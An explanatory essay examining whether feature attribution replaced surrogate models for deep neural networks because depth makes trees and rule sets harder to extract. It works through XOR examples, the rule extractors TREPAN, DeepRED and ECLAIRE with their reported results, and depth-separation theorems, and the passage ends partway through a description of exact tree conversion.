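# Surrogate models and feature attribution for deep neural networks: why attribution took over and what it leaves out

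## What is the argument for replacing surrogates with attributions?

A neural network is a computer model that learns from examples how to turn an input, such as a photograph or a patient's test results, into an output, such as a label or a diagnosis. Training adjusts the numerical weights in the network's many small computing units until its outputs fit the examples. The trained network can be very accurate without providing a readable explanation of how it gets from input to output. Researchers have tried to provide one since the late 1980s, and two of their main approaches are surrogate models and feature attribution.

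A surrogate is a simpler model, such as a decision tree or a set of IF-THEN rules, that imitates the trained network. Feature attribution leaves the network as it is and scores how much each input feature contributed to one output. For deep networks, which have many layers of units, attribution has become more popular than surrogates. According to *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues, 2019), a review of about 400 publications, researchers turned to attribution because surrogates get harder to build as the number of layers grows.

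### A network small enough to check by hand

Each unit in a network takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant (the bias), and applies a fixed non-linear function to the result. Perhaps the most common such function is ReLU(a) = max(0, a), which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into 0. Units are arranged in layers. The layers between the input and the output are called hidden layers, and the number of them is the network's depth.

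Jurafsky and Martin (2024), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a textbook, give an example with one hidden layer of two units, which they credit to Goodfellow and colleagues:

- h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)
- h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)
- f = h1 − 2·h2

(Their output unit applies a ReLU too, which changes nothing on the inputs below.)

| x1 | x2 | h1 | h2 | f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
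| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The output is 1 when exactly one of the two inputs is on, a function called "exclusive or", or XOR. The unit h1 equals the number of inputs that are on. The unit h2 is 0 unless both are on, in which case the output subtracts 2 from h1's value of 2. Minsky and Papert proved in 1969 that a single unit cannot compute XOR. Such a unit divides the inputs with a straight line, and no straight line separates (0,1) and (1,0) from (0,0) and (1,1). The hidden layer maps both (0,1) and (1,0) to h = (1,0), and a straight line can then separate the two groups.

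Few people would recognise XOR from the weights alone. A decision tree with four leaves makes it obvious:

```
Is x1 on?
    no:   Is x2 on?    no: answer 0    yes: answer 1
    yes:  Is x2 on?    no: answer 1    yes: answer 0
```

This tree is a surrogate for the network. It gives the same output on all four inputs, and a person can follow it without knowing what a ReLU is. It also converts directly into rules: IF x1 = 1 AND x2 = 0 THEN 1; IF x1 = 0 AND x2 = 1 THEN 1; otherwise 0.

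Fidelity, the standard measure of how well a surrogate imitates its network, is the share of inputs on which the two give the same output. *Rule-Extraction Methods From Feedforward Neural Networks* (El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado, 2023), a review of 89 papers, distinguishes fidelity from accuracy, which compares the surrogate's answers with the true ones. A surrogate with perfect fidelity makes the same mistakes as its network.

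A surrogate's fidelity depends on the inputs used to measure it. On the four 0/1 inputs, the tree scores 100%. Now let x1 and x2 take any value between 0 and 1, count the network's output as "yes" when f is above 0.5, and let the tree treat an input as "on" above 0.5. At (0.4, 0.4), the network computes f = 0.8, which is a yes, but the tree outputs no. Over the whole square, the two agree on three quarters of the area. The network's output depends only on the sum x1 + x2, so its boundaries are diagonal, while each split in the tree uses only one feature. A tree with more leaves could approximate the diagonals more closely with smaller steps.

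But more leaves make the tree harder to read. El Mekkaoui and colleagues measure comprehensibility by size, meaning the number of rules and the number of conditions in each. The thesis *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations* (2018) says that a tree must sometimes be so deep to match a network that it defeats the purpose of building one. Zhang, Tiňo and colleagues (2020), however, count a deep decision tree as interpretable in *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability* even if nobody could run through it in their head, and they say the same of the Linux source code. So there is no agreed size at which a faithful surrogate stops being readable. Faithfulness and readability conflict even for a network with a single hidden layer.

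### What an attribution gives instead

*Machine Learning in Epidemiology* (2026) defines feature attribution methods as those that assign to each feature its contribution to, or impact on, a chosen prediction. For example, we can compare the XOR network's output at (1,0) with its output at (0,0), a reference input called a baseline. The output rises from 0 to 1 and only x1 has changed, so x1 gets a score of 1 and x2 a score of 0. When the input is a photograph, the features are pixels, and researchers usually display the scores as a heatmap over the picture, also called a saliency map.

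These scores are a local explanation, while the tree is a global one. In *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Schwalbe and Finzel (2021) define a global explanation as one that covers the model's whole logic and a local explanation as one that covers an individual decision. The tree covers every 0/1 input, but the scores apply only to (1,0) and are swapped at (0,1). Zhang and colleagues observe that most rule extraction, which builds rule or tree surrogates from a trained network, is global, while most attribution is local.

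The well-known method LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) produces both a surrogate and an attribution. It generates variations on a single input, records the network's output for each, and fits a simple model, typically a linear one, to the results. The fitted model is a local surrogate because it imitates the network near that input, and *Surrogate Graph Partitioning for Spatial Prediction* (2025) classes it as one. A linear model also has one coefficient per feature, and a list of these coefficients is an attribution. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues put LIME under simplification, their word for building surrogates, while Zhang and colleagues put it under attribution. Which approach has more publications therefore depends on how LIME and its many variants are classified. The argument about layers makes most sense as a comparison between attributions and global surrogates,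 meaning trees and rule sets for the whole network.

### Where the argument appears, and the evidence for it

In their discussion of multi-layer neural networks, Barredo Arrieta and colleagues write that simplification becomes "more complex as the number of layers increases" and that, as a result, explanation by feature relevance (their term for attribution) has become progressively more popular. They cite nothing for either claim. The closest they come to support is an earlier remark that several simplification techniques exist for networks with one hidden layer but very few for networks with more. They then describe two attribution methods, deep Taylor decomposition and DeepLIFT. These examples show that researchers can compute attributions for deep networks, but not how hard it is to build surrogates for them.

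The same review is less one-sided elsewhere. Among methods that work on any kind of model, it found about as many publications on feature relevance as on simplification, and it predicted that simplification would keep playing a central role. Its preference for attribution appears in its discussion of neural networks and varies with the type of network. Its overview table lists simplification, feature relevance and visualisation as the usual tools for plain multi-layer networks, feature relevance and visualisation for convolutional networks (the standard design for images at the time), and only feature relevance for recurrent networks, which process sequences. That pattern fits the argument about layers, but it fits other accounts equally well, because convolutional and recurrent networks differ from plain networks in the kind of input they take as well as in their depth.

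An earlier version of the claim about difficulty appears in *DeepRED* (2016), which Barredo Arrieta and colleagues name as one of the few papers to tackle several hidden layers. In it, Zilke, Loza Mencía and Janssen present an algorithm for extracting rules from deep networks. They assert in the introduction, again without a citation, that a large number of layers makes comprehensible rules harder to extract. Their experiments could not have tested this, because the five networks they used, which have between two and five hidden layers, also differ in task, number of inputs and number of units. Two of their own remarks even count against the assertion. They expect most methods that look only at a network's inputs and outputs to work on deep networks without major changes, and they suggest that their algorithm would gain more from a deeper XOR network than from a shallower one.

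*Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (Belle and Papantonis, 2020) repeats both halves of the argument and calls the difficulty an intuitive observation. It cites the review by Barredo Arrieta and colleagues, so this is hardly an independent finding.

The remaining point, that few surrogate methods exist for deep networks, is true but is weak evidence that deep networks are hard to simplify. El Mekkaoui and colleagues also found, in the 89 papers they reviewed, that most methods suit shallow networks. By their account, the first rule-extraction method appeared in 1988, many followed in the 1990s, and the field then declined, possibly because interest in neural networks had fallen. Zhang and colleagues note that many of the methods that work through a network's connections predate deep learning. Their inventors designed them for the networks of their day, so there would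 have been a shortage of methods for deep networks even if those networks had been no harder to simplify.

Testing on small networks also continued after that period. One experiment in *xDNN(ASP)* (2026) extracts rules from networks with a single hidden layer, and the rules reach between 92.6% and 94% accuracy. The paper compares this with 91.8% ± 2.6 points for ECLAIRE, another rule extractor, on a network with three hidden layers. The comparison does not show that the two extra layers lower accuracy, because the difference is smaller than the stated margin and the algorithms differ as well as the networks.

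Other sources that give a reason for moving away from global surrogates do not mention layers. *Provably efficient, succinct, and precise explanations* (Blanc, Lange and Tan, 2021) argues for local explanations on the ground that some models are too complex for any simple global surrogate to represent faithfully. *Machine Learning in Epidemiology* attributes the difficulty of interpreting neural networks to their size and complexity. Deep networks tend to be large, and people train them on hard problems, so it is easy to blame depth when the cause is the network's size or the difficulty of the problem.

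### The four premises

The argument needs three premises to explain why attributions replaced surrogates, and a fourth to justify using attributions in their place.

1. Adding hidden layers makes it harder to build a surrogate that is both faithful and readable.
2. Adding hidden layers does not make attributions harder to obtain in the same way.
3. This difference explains why researchers moved from surrogates to attributions.
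4. Attributions do enough of a surrogate's job to take its place.

Barredo Arrieta and colleagues state premises 1 and 3. They don't state premise 2, but the argument needs it, because extra layers would give nobody a reason to switch if they made both kinds of explanation harder at the same rate. Premise 4 doesn't appear in their passage either, and elsewhere they describe feature relevance as an indirect way of explaining a model.

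Running times, theorems about the size of trees, and the publication record can settle Premises 1 to 3, which are about causes and practical difficulties. Premise 1 first needs a clearer definition of "harder", which could mean that no algorithm exists, that the algorithms take too long, or that even the smallest faithful surrogate is too big to read. Some of the difficulty has nothing to do with the network. Constructing an optimal decision tree is NP-complete, as *Surrogate Graph Partitioning for Spatial Prediction* notes, so no known method is fast in every case, and practical tree-builders rely on rules of thumb.

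Premise 1 also can't hold for every network if "harder" refers to the size of the surrogate. We can give the XOR network a second hidden layer that copies the first, with g1 = ReLU(h1) and g2 = ReLU(h2), and let the output be g1 − 2·g2. The copies are exact because h1 and h2 are never negative. The network is now twice as deep but computes the same function, so the same four-leaf tree still imitates it perfectly, and would do so even after ten more such layers. The smallest faithful tree depends on the function the network computes, so premise 1 has to be a claim about the functions that deep networks typically learn, or about the algorithms that look for surrogates by working through the layers.

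Premise 2 is similarly ambiguous. An attribution contains one number per feature however many layers the network has, so extra layers don't make it too large to read, as can happen with a tree. But the numbers may still be wrong. In the same discussion, Barredo Arrieta and colleagues report a finding that most attribution methods for multi-layer networks violate two basic conditions that such methods should meet. Premise 3 could be false even if premises 1 and 2 were true, because researchers may have had other reasons to change methods.

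Premise 4 is about what an explanation contains, so evidence about how practical each method is cannot settle it. The XOR tree shows what the network will do on each of the four inputs. The scores 1 and 0 describe how the network arrived at its output on one of them. Zhang and colleagues rank types of explanation by explanatory power and put rules at the top, with attribution two places lower, above only explanation by example. They consider a saliency map incomplete because the person looking at it has to supply the rest of the explanation, by thinking something like "the model chose this label because it focused on that part of the image". The ranking is a judgement that depends partly on their definition of an ideal explanation as a logical rule or something that converts into one. Even so, it raises an objection to premise 4 that the other three premises cannot answer. Even if deep networks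 did make surrogates impractical, and researchers gave them up for that reason, they may still have lost something they needed.

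## How is a surrogate extracted from a network, and what does each layer add?

Whether an extra hidden layer makes a surrogate harder to build depends first on the extraction method. Some methods use only the network's inputs and outputs. Others describe each hidden unit and then combine the descriptions, so every layer adds work.

Andrews, Diederich and Tickle (1995), in *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules*, introduced the classification that most later surveys follow. As El Mekkaoui and colleagues set it out, it sorts methods along five dimensions:

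- rule form, such as plain IF-THEN rules or fuzzy rules with conditions like "x is high"
- translucency, or how far the method looks into the network
- portability, or whether the method needs a special architecture or training procedure
- rule quality, which covers accuracy, fidelity, comprehensibility and consistency (whether the rules give similar predictions when somebody retrains the network)
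- complexity, or how the running time grows

Translucency, or how much a method uses of the network's internals, matters most for the argument about layers. Pedagogical methods use only inputs and outputs. Decompositional methods find rules for each hidden and output unit and combine them into rules for the whole network. Eclectic methods use some information from inside the network but produce rules that relate inputs directly to outputs. Tickle, Andrews and colleagues (1998) observed in *Truth will come to light* that most early methods of all kinds were for feedforward networks, in which signals run from input to output without loops.

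### TREPAN, which ignores the layers

The simplest pedagogical method is to run the training examples through the network, record the labels it produces, and fit a decision tree to them. An ordinary tree-builder runs short of data as the tree grows, because each split divides the examples between two branches, leaving very few for choosing the splits near the bottom.

Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (1996), avoided this problem with an algorithm called TREPAN. A trained network can label any input, so TREPAN can generate new examples wherever it needs them in the tree. To choose a split at a node, it draws random feature values that satisfy all the conditions on the path to that node and uses the network to label them. In the experiments, it considered at least 1,000 examples before every split.

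TREPAN also grows the tree in an unusual order. It next expands the node n with the highest value of

reach(n) × (1 − fidelity(n)),

where reach(n) is the estimated share of inputs that arrive at the node and fidelity(n) is the estimated share of those on which the tree already agrees with the network. A node that receives 10% of inputs and gets half of them wrong scores 0.05. It goes ahead of a node that receives 40% and gets a tenth of them wrong, which scores 0.04. The splits themselves can be "m-of-n" conditions, such as "at least two of these three statements are true". A branch stops growing when nearly everything that reaches its end belongs to one class, and the whole tree stops at a size limit, which Craven and Shavlik set at 15 internal nodes.

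On four tasks, TREPAN's trees agreed with their networks on 95.9% of test cases (congressional voting records), 94.1% (heart disease), 92.4% (protein-coding regions in DNA) and 85.7% (promoters, also DNA regions). The trees had between 9 and 12 internal nodes on average. For protein coding, the standard tree-builder C4.5, trained directly on the original data, produced a slightly less accurate tree with 155 internal nodes. Node counts slightly overstate TREPAN's advantage in size, because one m-of-n split can contain several conditions. Counted by conditions, its protein-coding tree had 36, compared with 155 for C4.5.

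None of these networks had more than one hidden layer, so the figures don't show how well TREPAN works on deeper ones. But the algorithm doesn't use the network's architecture, and Craven and Shavlik point out that it would work just as well on a classifier that isn't a neural network. Adding a hidden layer makes each query somewhat slower and changes no other step. A more serious limitation is that TREPAN draws each feature's value separately, so it can generate patients whose age, blood pressure and symptoms would never occur together, and use part of a 15-node tree to describe them.

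### CRED, for a single hidden layer

Many early decompositional methods searched for the combinations of inputs that switch a unit on. El Mekkaoui and colleagues note that a unit with n binary inputs can have as many as 2ⁿ of these combinations. With 20 inputs, that is over a million for a single unit in one layer. Decompositional extraction therefore required a lot of computation well before anyone tried it on deep networks, because of the number of connections into each unit.

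In 2001 Sato and Tsukimoto published CRED (Continuous/discrete Rule Extractor via Decision tree induction), which replaces that search with decision trees. Zilke and colleagues describe it in detail because they built DeepRED on it. The XOR network from the previous section, with h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2) and h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1), is small enough to show every step.

1. Run the training inputs through the network, record the hidden values, and fit a tree that predicts the output from them. For XOR, one rule is enough: IF h1 > 0.5 AND h2 ≤ 0.5 THEN 1.
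2. For each condition in that rule, fit a new tree that predicts from the inputs whether the condition holds. The condition h1 > 0.5 holds if x1 = 1, or if x1 = 0 and x2 = 1. The condition h2 ≤ 0.5 holds if x1 = 0, or if x1 = 1 and x2 = 0.
3. Put the input conditions in place of the hidden ones, in every combination.

There are two ways to satisfy each hidden condition, which makes four combinations:

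| h1 > 0.5 because | h2 ≤ 0.5 because | Combined rule |
|---|---|---|
| x1 = 1 | x1 = 0 | impossible |
| x1 = 1 | x1 = 1 and x2 = 0 | IF x1 = 1 AND x2 = 0 THEN 1 |
| x1 = 0 and x2 = 1 | x1 = 0 | IF x1 = 0 AND x2 = 1 THEN 1 |
| x1 = 0 and x2 = 1 | x1 = 1 and x2 = 0 | impossible |

Deleting the impossible combinations and repeated conditions leaves two rules, which are the surrogate we wrote by hand earlier. The multiplication in the third step is harmless here because two times two is only four, but it becomes the main problem with more layers.

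### DeepRED and the multiplication of rules

DeepRED repeats CRED's procedure for every hidden layer. It handles one output class at a time and works backwards from the output:

1. Fit a tree that predicts the class from the values in the last hidden layer, and turn it into rules.
2. Collect every distinct condition in those rules, for example "unit 3 is above 0.5". For each one, fit a new tree that predicts from the next layer down whether the condition holds.
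3. Repeat until the conditions on the first hidden layer have trees in terms of the network's inputs.
4. Merge. Starting at the top, replace each condition by the rules for it one layer down, in every combination. Then delete rules that no input can satisfy (i1 < 0.1 AND i1 > 0.2) and conditions that add nothing (i1 > 0.4 next to i1 > 0.5). Go on to the next layer.

The number of trees in steps 1 to 3 depends on how many distinct conditions turn up, since DeepRED never fits the same tree twice. In step 4, however, the number of rules can grow quickly. Suppose we start with one rule with two conditions, and each condition at every layer can be replaced by any of three rules with two conditions each. The first substitution gives 3 × 3 = 9 rules. Each has four conditions, so the next substitution turns each into 3⁴ = 81 rules, for a total of 729.

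| Substitutions | Rules | Conditions per rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 9 | 4 |
| 2 | 729 | 8 |
| 3 | 4,782,969 | 16 |

These counts are before any deletion. After k substitutions there are 3 to the power 2ᵏ⁺¹ − 2 rules, so the exponent roughly doubles with each layer. A network with three hidden layers needs three substitutions, and a fourth would bring the total to about 206 trillion rules.

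How fast the total grows depends heavily on the assumptions. If each alternative had one condition instead of two, the rules would still have two conditions after every step, and the totals would be 9, 81 and 729. If each condition had only one alternative with one condition, the total would not grow. The copying layers we added to the XOR network in the previous section are an example, since "g1 is above 0.5" means exactly "h1 is above 0.5". How much a layer adds therefore depends on how many threshold rules it takes to describe its units in terms of the layer below.

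Most of the 4.8 million rules would also be useless. If the trees fit the training data exactly, no training example can satisfy more than one of the rules, because the alternatives for a condition are separate branches of one tree. With 20,000 training examples, at least 99.5% of the rules would apply to none of them. Zilke and colleagues report that deleting impossible rules and redundant conditions saves a lot of time and memory. But DeepRED deletes them only after merging a pair of layers, so the computer first needs enough memory to hold all the combinations.

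Errors can also build up across layers, because the trees are approximations and each layer's trees translate the output of other trees. If three successive translations each went wrong on a different 5% of inputs, the finished rules could be wrong on 15%. In his master's thesis on DeepRED, *Extracting Rules from Deep Neural Networks*, Zilke lists this build-up among the difficulties of working through several layers.

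### What happened when DeepRED ran

Zilke and colleagues tested DeepRED on five networks. They varied how finely the trees divided the data, how much of the training data the algorithm could use, and whether a pruning step first removed inputs the network did not need. Each run had 10,000 megabytes of memory and 24 hours to finish.

| Network | Inputs | Hidden layers | Runs | Completed | Out of memory | Out of time |
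|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial task I | 5 | 2 | 36 | 11 | 24 | 1 |
| Artificial task II | 5 | 2 | 36 | 23 | 13 | 0 |
| Letter recognition | 16 | 2 | 36 | 26 | 10 | 0 |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 784 | 2 | 21 | 4 | 7 | 10 |
| Eight-input parity | 8 | 5 | 12 | 12 | 0 | 0 |

Of the 141 runs, 65 (about 46%) failed, 54 of them because they ran out of memory. Zilke traced every memory failure to the merging step, which fits the arithmetic above. The time failures came from large training sets, on which his version of C4.5 was slow.

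So merging does break down in practice, but the failures don't increase with depth. All 65 happened on networks with two hidden layers, and none on the network with five. DeepRED also completed twice as many runs on the network for one artificial task as on the network for the other. Depth can't explain that gap, because both networks have the same layout, with ten and then five hidden units. The gap could come from the tasks' different underlying rules or from the amount of training data, since the first task has about six times as many examples.

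On MNIST, one DeepRED run extracted 275,104 rules, and 24 hours were not enough to finish measuring their fidelity. DeepRED's best completed rule set reached about 94% fidelity with 120,426 conditions. A pedagogical baseline, which fitted a C4.5 tree to the network's outputs, also reached about 94%, with eight conditions. This two-layer network therefore had a short and fairly faithful surrogate, which DeepRED did not find by extracting rules through the hidden layers.

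On the first artificial task, the hidden layers did help. The correct answer there depends partly on comparisons between features, such as whether x3 is greater than x4, which are hard to represent with trees that split on one feature at a time. DeepRED produced four rules with twelve conditions and about 93% fidelity, while a comparable baseline result had 35 rules with 265 conditions and about 92% fidelity. But DeepRED's rules left out the comparisons and captured only the simpler parts of the task. On the second artificial task, which a tree can represent easily, the baseline's rule set was shorter and more faithful.

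The parity network detects whether an odd number of its eight inputs are on. Zilke and colleagues set its weights by hand to form three layers of two-input XORs, with four feeding into two and those two feeding into one. DeepRED's most accurate rule sets for it matched the network perfectly and had 128 rules of eight conditions each, or 1,024 conditions in total. The number of rules comes from the same multiplication. An XOR takes two rules of two conditions each. Each of those conditions is itself the result of an XOR, so it can be replaced by either of two pairs of conditions. This gives 2 × 2² = 8 rules of four conditions, and one more level gives 8 × 2⁴ = 128 rules of eight. The growth stops there only because the inputs run out. With sixteen inputs there would be 32,768 rules, and no method could express parity in this rule format with fewer.

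Using the layers made extraction possible for parity. The baseline never did better than guessing on unseen inputs, while DeepRED, given 150 of the 256 possible inputs, found rules that were correct on the other 106. Learning a tree for one small XOR requires only the four combinations of that XOR's two inputs, which turn up quickly in any sample.

To test premise 1 properly, one would train networks of different depths to about the same accuracy on the same task, then run the same extractor on each. In the thesis section on the effect of more hidden layers, Zilke describes his experience with DeepRED but no such experiment. He adds that extra layers can, in the worst case, make the intermediate rules of a decompositional method grow exponentially.

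### ECLAIRE, which avoids the chain

DeepRED's rules multiply because it replaces conditions one at a time and then has to combine the replacements. In ECLAIRE, Espinosa Zarlenga, Shams and Jamnik (2021), in *Efficient Decompositional Rule Extraction for Deep Neural Networks*, replace whole rules instead, and they connect every hidden layer straight to the inputs:

1. For each hidden layer separately, fit a tree that predicts the network's label from the values in that layer, and turn it into rules.
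2. For each of those rules, find the training examples that satisfy the entire IF part. Fit a new tree that predicts this from the network's inputs.
3. Turn every branch of the new tree that ends in "true" into a rule with the original conclusion. Put the rules from all the layers into one set, which settles disagreements by majority vote.

If the tree for the whole IF part of the earlier two-condition rule has three "true" branches, ECLAIRE writes three rules where DeepRED would write nine. Because each extra layer now adds rules instead of multiplying them, a network with three hidden layers and one such rule per layer ends up with nine rules, compared with 4,782,969 for the chain of substitutions.

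Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues also prove a bound on the running time. A tree that a standard algorithm grows from N training examples has at most N leaves, so each hidden layer yields at most N rules. Each rule then needs one check against the training data and one new tree. With the tree-builder C5.0, the successor to C4.5, the total time grows no faster than

d × N³ × m,

where d is the number of hidden layers and m is the largest number of units in any layer (counting the inputs). Doubling the depth at most doubles the bound, while doubling the training data multiplies it by eight. They describe ECLAIRE as, to their knowledge, the first decompositional method that runs in polynomial time on any deep network. Polynomial time does not guarantee a short result, however. By the same reasoning, the finished set could contain up to d × N² rules.

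They compared ECLAIRE with DeepRED and with REM-D, Shams and colleagues' version of DeepRED. REM-D ran faster than DeepRED on all six tasks, with similar fidelity. The table gives fidelity, number of rules and running time, averaged over five splits of the data. The last column shows a pedagogical baseline, a C5.0 tree fitted to the network's outputs on the training examples.

| Task | Hidden layers | REM-D | ECLAIRE | Outputs only |
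|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR with eight irrelevant features | 3 | 88.2%, 3,337 rules, 116 s | 91.4%, 87 rules, 4 s | 53%, 1 rule, under 1 s |
| Breast cancer, receptor status | 2 | 92.3%, 1,573 rules, 155 s | 94.7%, 48 rules, 61 s | 93.0%, 22 rules, 21 s |
| Breast cancer, tumour type | 2 | 89.4%, 71 rules, 129 s | 89.4%, 30 rules, 54 s | 89.3%, 13 rules, 17 s |
| MAGIC (gamma rays) | 3 | 81.1%, 3,617 rules, 356 s | 87.4%, 396 rules, 58 s | 85.4%, 58 rules, 3 s |
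| MiniBooNE (neutrinos) | 5 | 87.3%, 1,183 rules, 2,981 s | 94.6%, 1,485 rules, 2,931 s | 94.1%, 151 rules, 87 s |
| Letter recognition, 26 classes | 2 | 4.0%, 13,144 rules, 1,577 s | 55.7%, 1,219 rules, 473 s | 60.3%, 468 rules, 5 s |

ECLAIRE matched or beat REM-D's fidelity on every task and usually needed far fewer rules. Its rule counts also varied less. On the XOR task, ECLAIRE averaged 87 rules with a standard deviation of 16, while REM-D averaged 3,337 with a standard deviation of 6,281. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues attribute REM-D's variation to the way it merges rules. Small changes in the data change the trees considerably, and the multiplication involved in merging magnifies those changes. On MiniBooNE the two methods took almost the same time, but only because REM-D used much coarser trees. With finer trees, most of its runs on the large datasets exceeded the six-hour limit.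 All the fidelity figures are probably a little high because the table reports the setting that did best on the test data for each method.

ECLAIRE compares less favourably with the pedagogical baseline, a tree built without using the hidden layers. On every task except XOR, the tree came within about two points of ECLAIRE or beat it, with less than half as many rules and in a fraction of the time. On MiniBooNE, the deepest network, the tree's fidelity was half a point lower, but it had a tenth as many rules. The tree seems the better surrogate for a person who has to read the result. ECLAIRE's rules also decide by vote, so a reader must find and count all the rules that apply to an input to know the answer.

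Looking inside the network helped on the XOR task. Each input has ten random numbers between 0 and 1, and the right answer is the XOR of the first two after rounding. Neither of these two features predicts the answer without the other, so a tree-builder that looks for the best single split finds no useful one, and the baseline returned an empty rule. (TREPAN generates extra examples, which might have helped, but neither group ran it on its deep networks.) The other methods did find rules, but their rule sets were far from the best available. The network was right on 96.6% of test inputs, and the four-leaf XOR tree from the previous section, with its splits at 0.5, is right on all of them. That tree therefore agrees with the network 96.6% of the time, which makes it more faithful than ECLAIRE's 87 rules as well as much shorter. So a small, faithful surrogate for this three-layer network exists,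 but the methods didn't find it.

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues use MAGIC and MiniBooNE to study how the methods scale with network depth and dataset size, but MiniBooNE has both the deeper network and the larger dataset. ECLAIRE took about 50 times as long on MiniBooNE as on MAGIC. Going from three hidden layers to five raises the bound on running time by two thirds, while going from 19,020 training examples to 130,065 raises it about 320-fold. The larger dataset is therefore a much more likely explanation for the slowdown than the two extra layers. It is also easier to deal with, because using only half of the training examples roughly halved both the extraction time and the number of rules, and lowered fidelity by at most half a percentage point.

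### How many methods work on deep networks

El Mekkaoui and colleagues identified 81 distinct methods in the papers they reviewed, 78 of them global. They say that some of those meant for shallow networks (at most three hidden layers) can be adapted to deeper ones, but they don't give a number. Their tables allow a rough count. About two dozen of the methods are pedagogical, and these place no requirements on the network's structure. Among the decompositional methods, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues knew of only DeepRED and REM-D that could handle any deep network before ECLAIRE. That makes nearly 30 methods out of 81, or about a third, that could at least run on a network with many layers. (One or two others handle several hidden layers but require a particular way of training the network.)

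El Mekkaoui and colleagues recommend pedagogical surrogates for deep networks, but warn that they are only approximations. They reject methods that search for the inputs with the highest score for a class, because each added layer makes the search more complicated. One of their objections to decompositional methods is that rules about single units make sense only if each unit acts like a yes-or-no statement about something meaningful. In trained networks, they argue, many units together represent each concept, and each unit helps represent many concepts. A condition such as "unit 3 is above 0.5" may therefore not correspond to anything a person could name. The parity network, on which DeepRED was most successful, is an exception, because Zilke and colleagues chose its weights so that each unit would perform a specific logical function.

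## Does depth itself make a network harder to simplify?

As the copying layers in the XOR network showed, the smallest faithful tree depends on the function a network computes, not on its number of layers. If we leave aside algorithms that work through the layers, premise 1 must therefore mean that deep networks compute functions that only large trees or rule sets can imitate. This has been proved for some deep networks, but most of the evidence suggests that it is false for the networks people train.

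### How composition multiplies linear regions

A ReLU unit is either off, with output 0, or on, with output equal to its weighted sum. As long as no unit switches, the network computes a single linear function of its inputs. *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues, 2014) defines a linear region as a maximal connected set of inputs on which the network computes a single linear function, and uses the number of regions to measure how flexible a network is. The XOR network from the first section has two regions on the unit square, separated by the diagonal x1 + x2 = 1. Its output is x1 + x2 below the diagonal and 2 − (x1 + x2) above it.

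Since that output depends only on the sum, we can replace the two inputs by their average, x. The same two units then compute the tent map:

g(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − ½)

Between 0 and 1, the tent map g rises from 0 to a peak of 1 at x = ½ and falls back to 0. A second hidden layer can apply g to the result, giving g(g(x)). As x goes from 0 to ½, g(x) passes through every value from 0 to 1, so g(g(x)) traces a full tent. As x goes from ½ to 1, g(x) passes through the same values in reverse, so g(g(x)) traces a second tent. The composed function has two peaks and four linear pieces. Each further layer adds two units and doubles the number of pieces.

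| Tent layers | Units | Linear pieces on [0, 1] | Most pieces from one hidden layer with as many units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 6 | 8 | 7 |
| 5 | 10 | 32 | 11 |
| 10 | 20 | 1,024 | 21 |

The last column grows slowly because, with one input, each unit in a single hidden layer adds at most one bend. Montúfar and colleagues compare a layer to a fold in a sheet of paper. A cut through the folded paper shows up in several places when the sheet is unfolded. Likewise, a bend that a late layer adds appears at every input that the earlier layers have folded onto the same point.

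Suppose we count the ten-layer network's output as "yes" when it is above ½. Each of the 1,024 pieces crosses ½ once, so the answer changes 1,024 times between x = 0 and x = 1, and a decision tree that splits on x needs 1,024 splits to copy it. Much smaller trees do little better than guessing. Each leaf gives a single answer while the network's answer alternates at equal intervals, so a leaf gains at most half an interval over guessing. If inputs are spread evenly, a tree with L leaves agrees with the network on at most ½ + L/2,048 of them. That is about 51% for a tree with 15 splits, the limit Craven and Shavlik set for TREPAN, and 75% for a tree with 512 leaves.

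In *Benefits of depth in neural networks*, Telgarsky (2016) used this kind of counting to prove a general theorem. For every whole number k, there is a function that a ReLU network computes with 2k³ + 8 layers and 3k³ + 12 units, but that no decision tree with up to 2^(k³) nodes can approximate with an average error below 1/64 over the unit cube. For k = 3, the network has 62 layers and 93 units, and a tree with 134 million nodes is still too small. Allowing splits on weighted sums of several features does not help, because a tree with n nodes still divides any straight line through the input space into at most n stretches with different outputs. Adding trees together doesn't help much either, since the theorem also covers weighted combinations of trees with the same total number of nodes.

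So premise 1 is true of some deep networks, and no future extraction algorithm will find small trees for them. But the theorem guarantees only that such functions exist. The survey *Approximation Theory for Neural Networks* (2026) likewise says that depth is an advantage for certain classes of functions. The tent map also has a single input, which favours depth. *Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (Serra, Tjandraatmadja and Ramalingam, 2017) showed that a deep ReLU network can have more linear regions than every one-layer network with the same number of units only if it has more units than inputs. MNIST has 784 inputs, so a deep network with 500 units cannot have more regions there than the maximum for a single layer of 500.

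### Turning a network into a tree exactly

Linear regions also give a way to convert any ReLU network into a tree with perfect fidelity on every possible input. Nguyen, Kasmarik and Abbass (2020), in *Towards Interpretable ANNs*, call their version EC-DT, short for Exact-Convertible Decision Tree. It works as follows:

1. Take the units of the first hidden layer one at a time. For each, add a split that asks whether its weighted sum is above 0.
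2. Each path down the tree now records which of those units are on. The units that are off contribute nothing to the next layer, and the others pass on their weighted sums unchanged. The weighted sums in the next layer are therefore weighted sums of the original inputs, with coefficients that depend on the path.
3. Add a split for each unit in the next layer, using those coefficients, and continue to the last hidden layer.
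4. At each leaf, write down the linear function that the network computes for that combination of on and off units.
5. Delete every leaf whose conditions contradict one another.

For the XOR network, the two splits test whether x1 + x2 is above 0 and whether it is above 1. One of the four leaves is impossible, because any sum above 1 is also above 0. The other three contain the functions 0, x1 + x2 and 2 − (x1 + x2).

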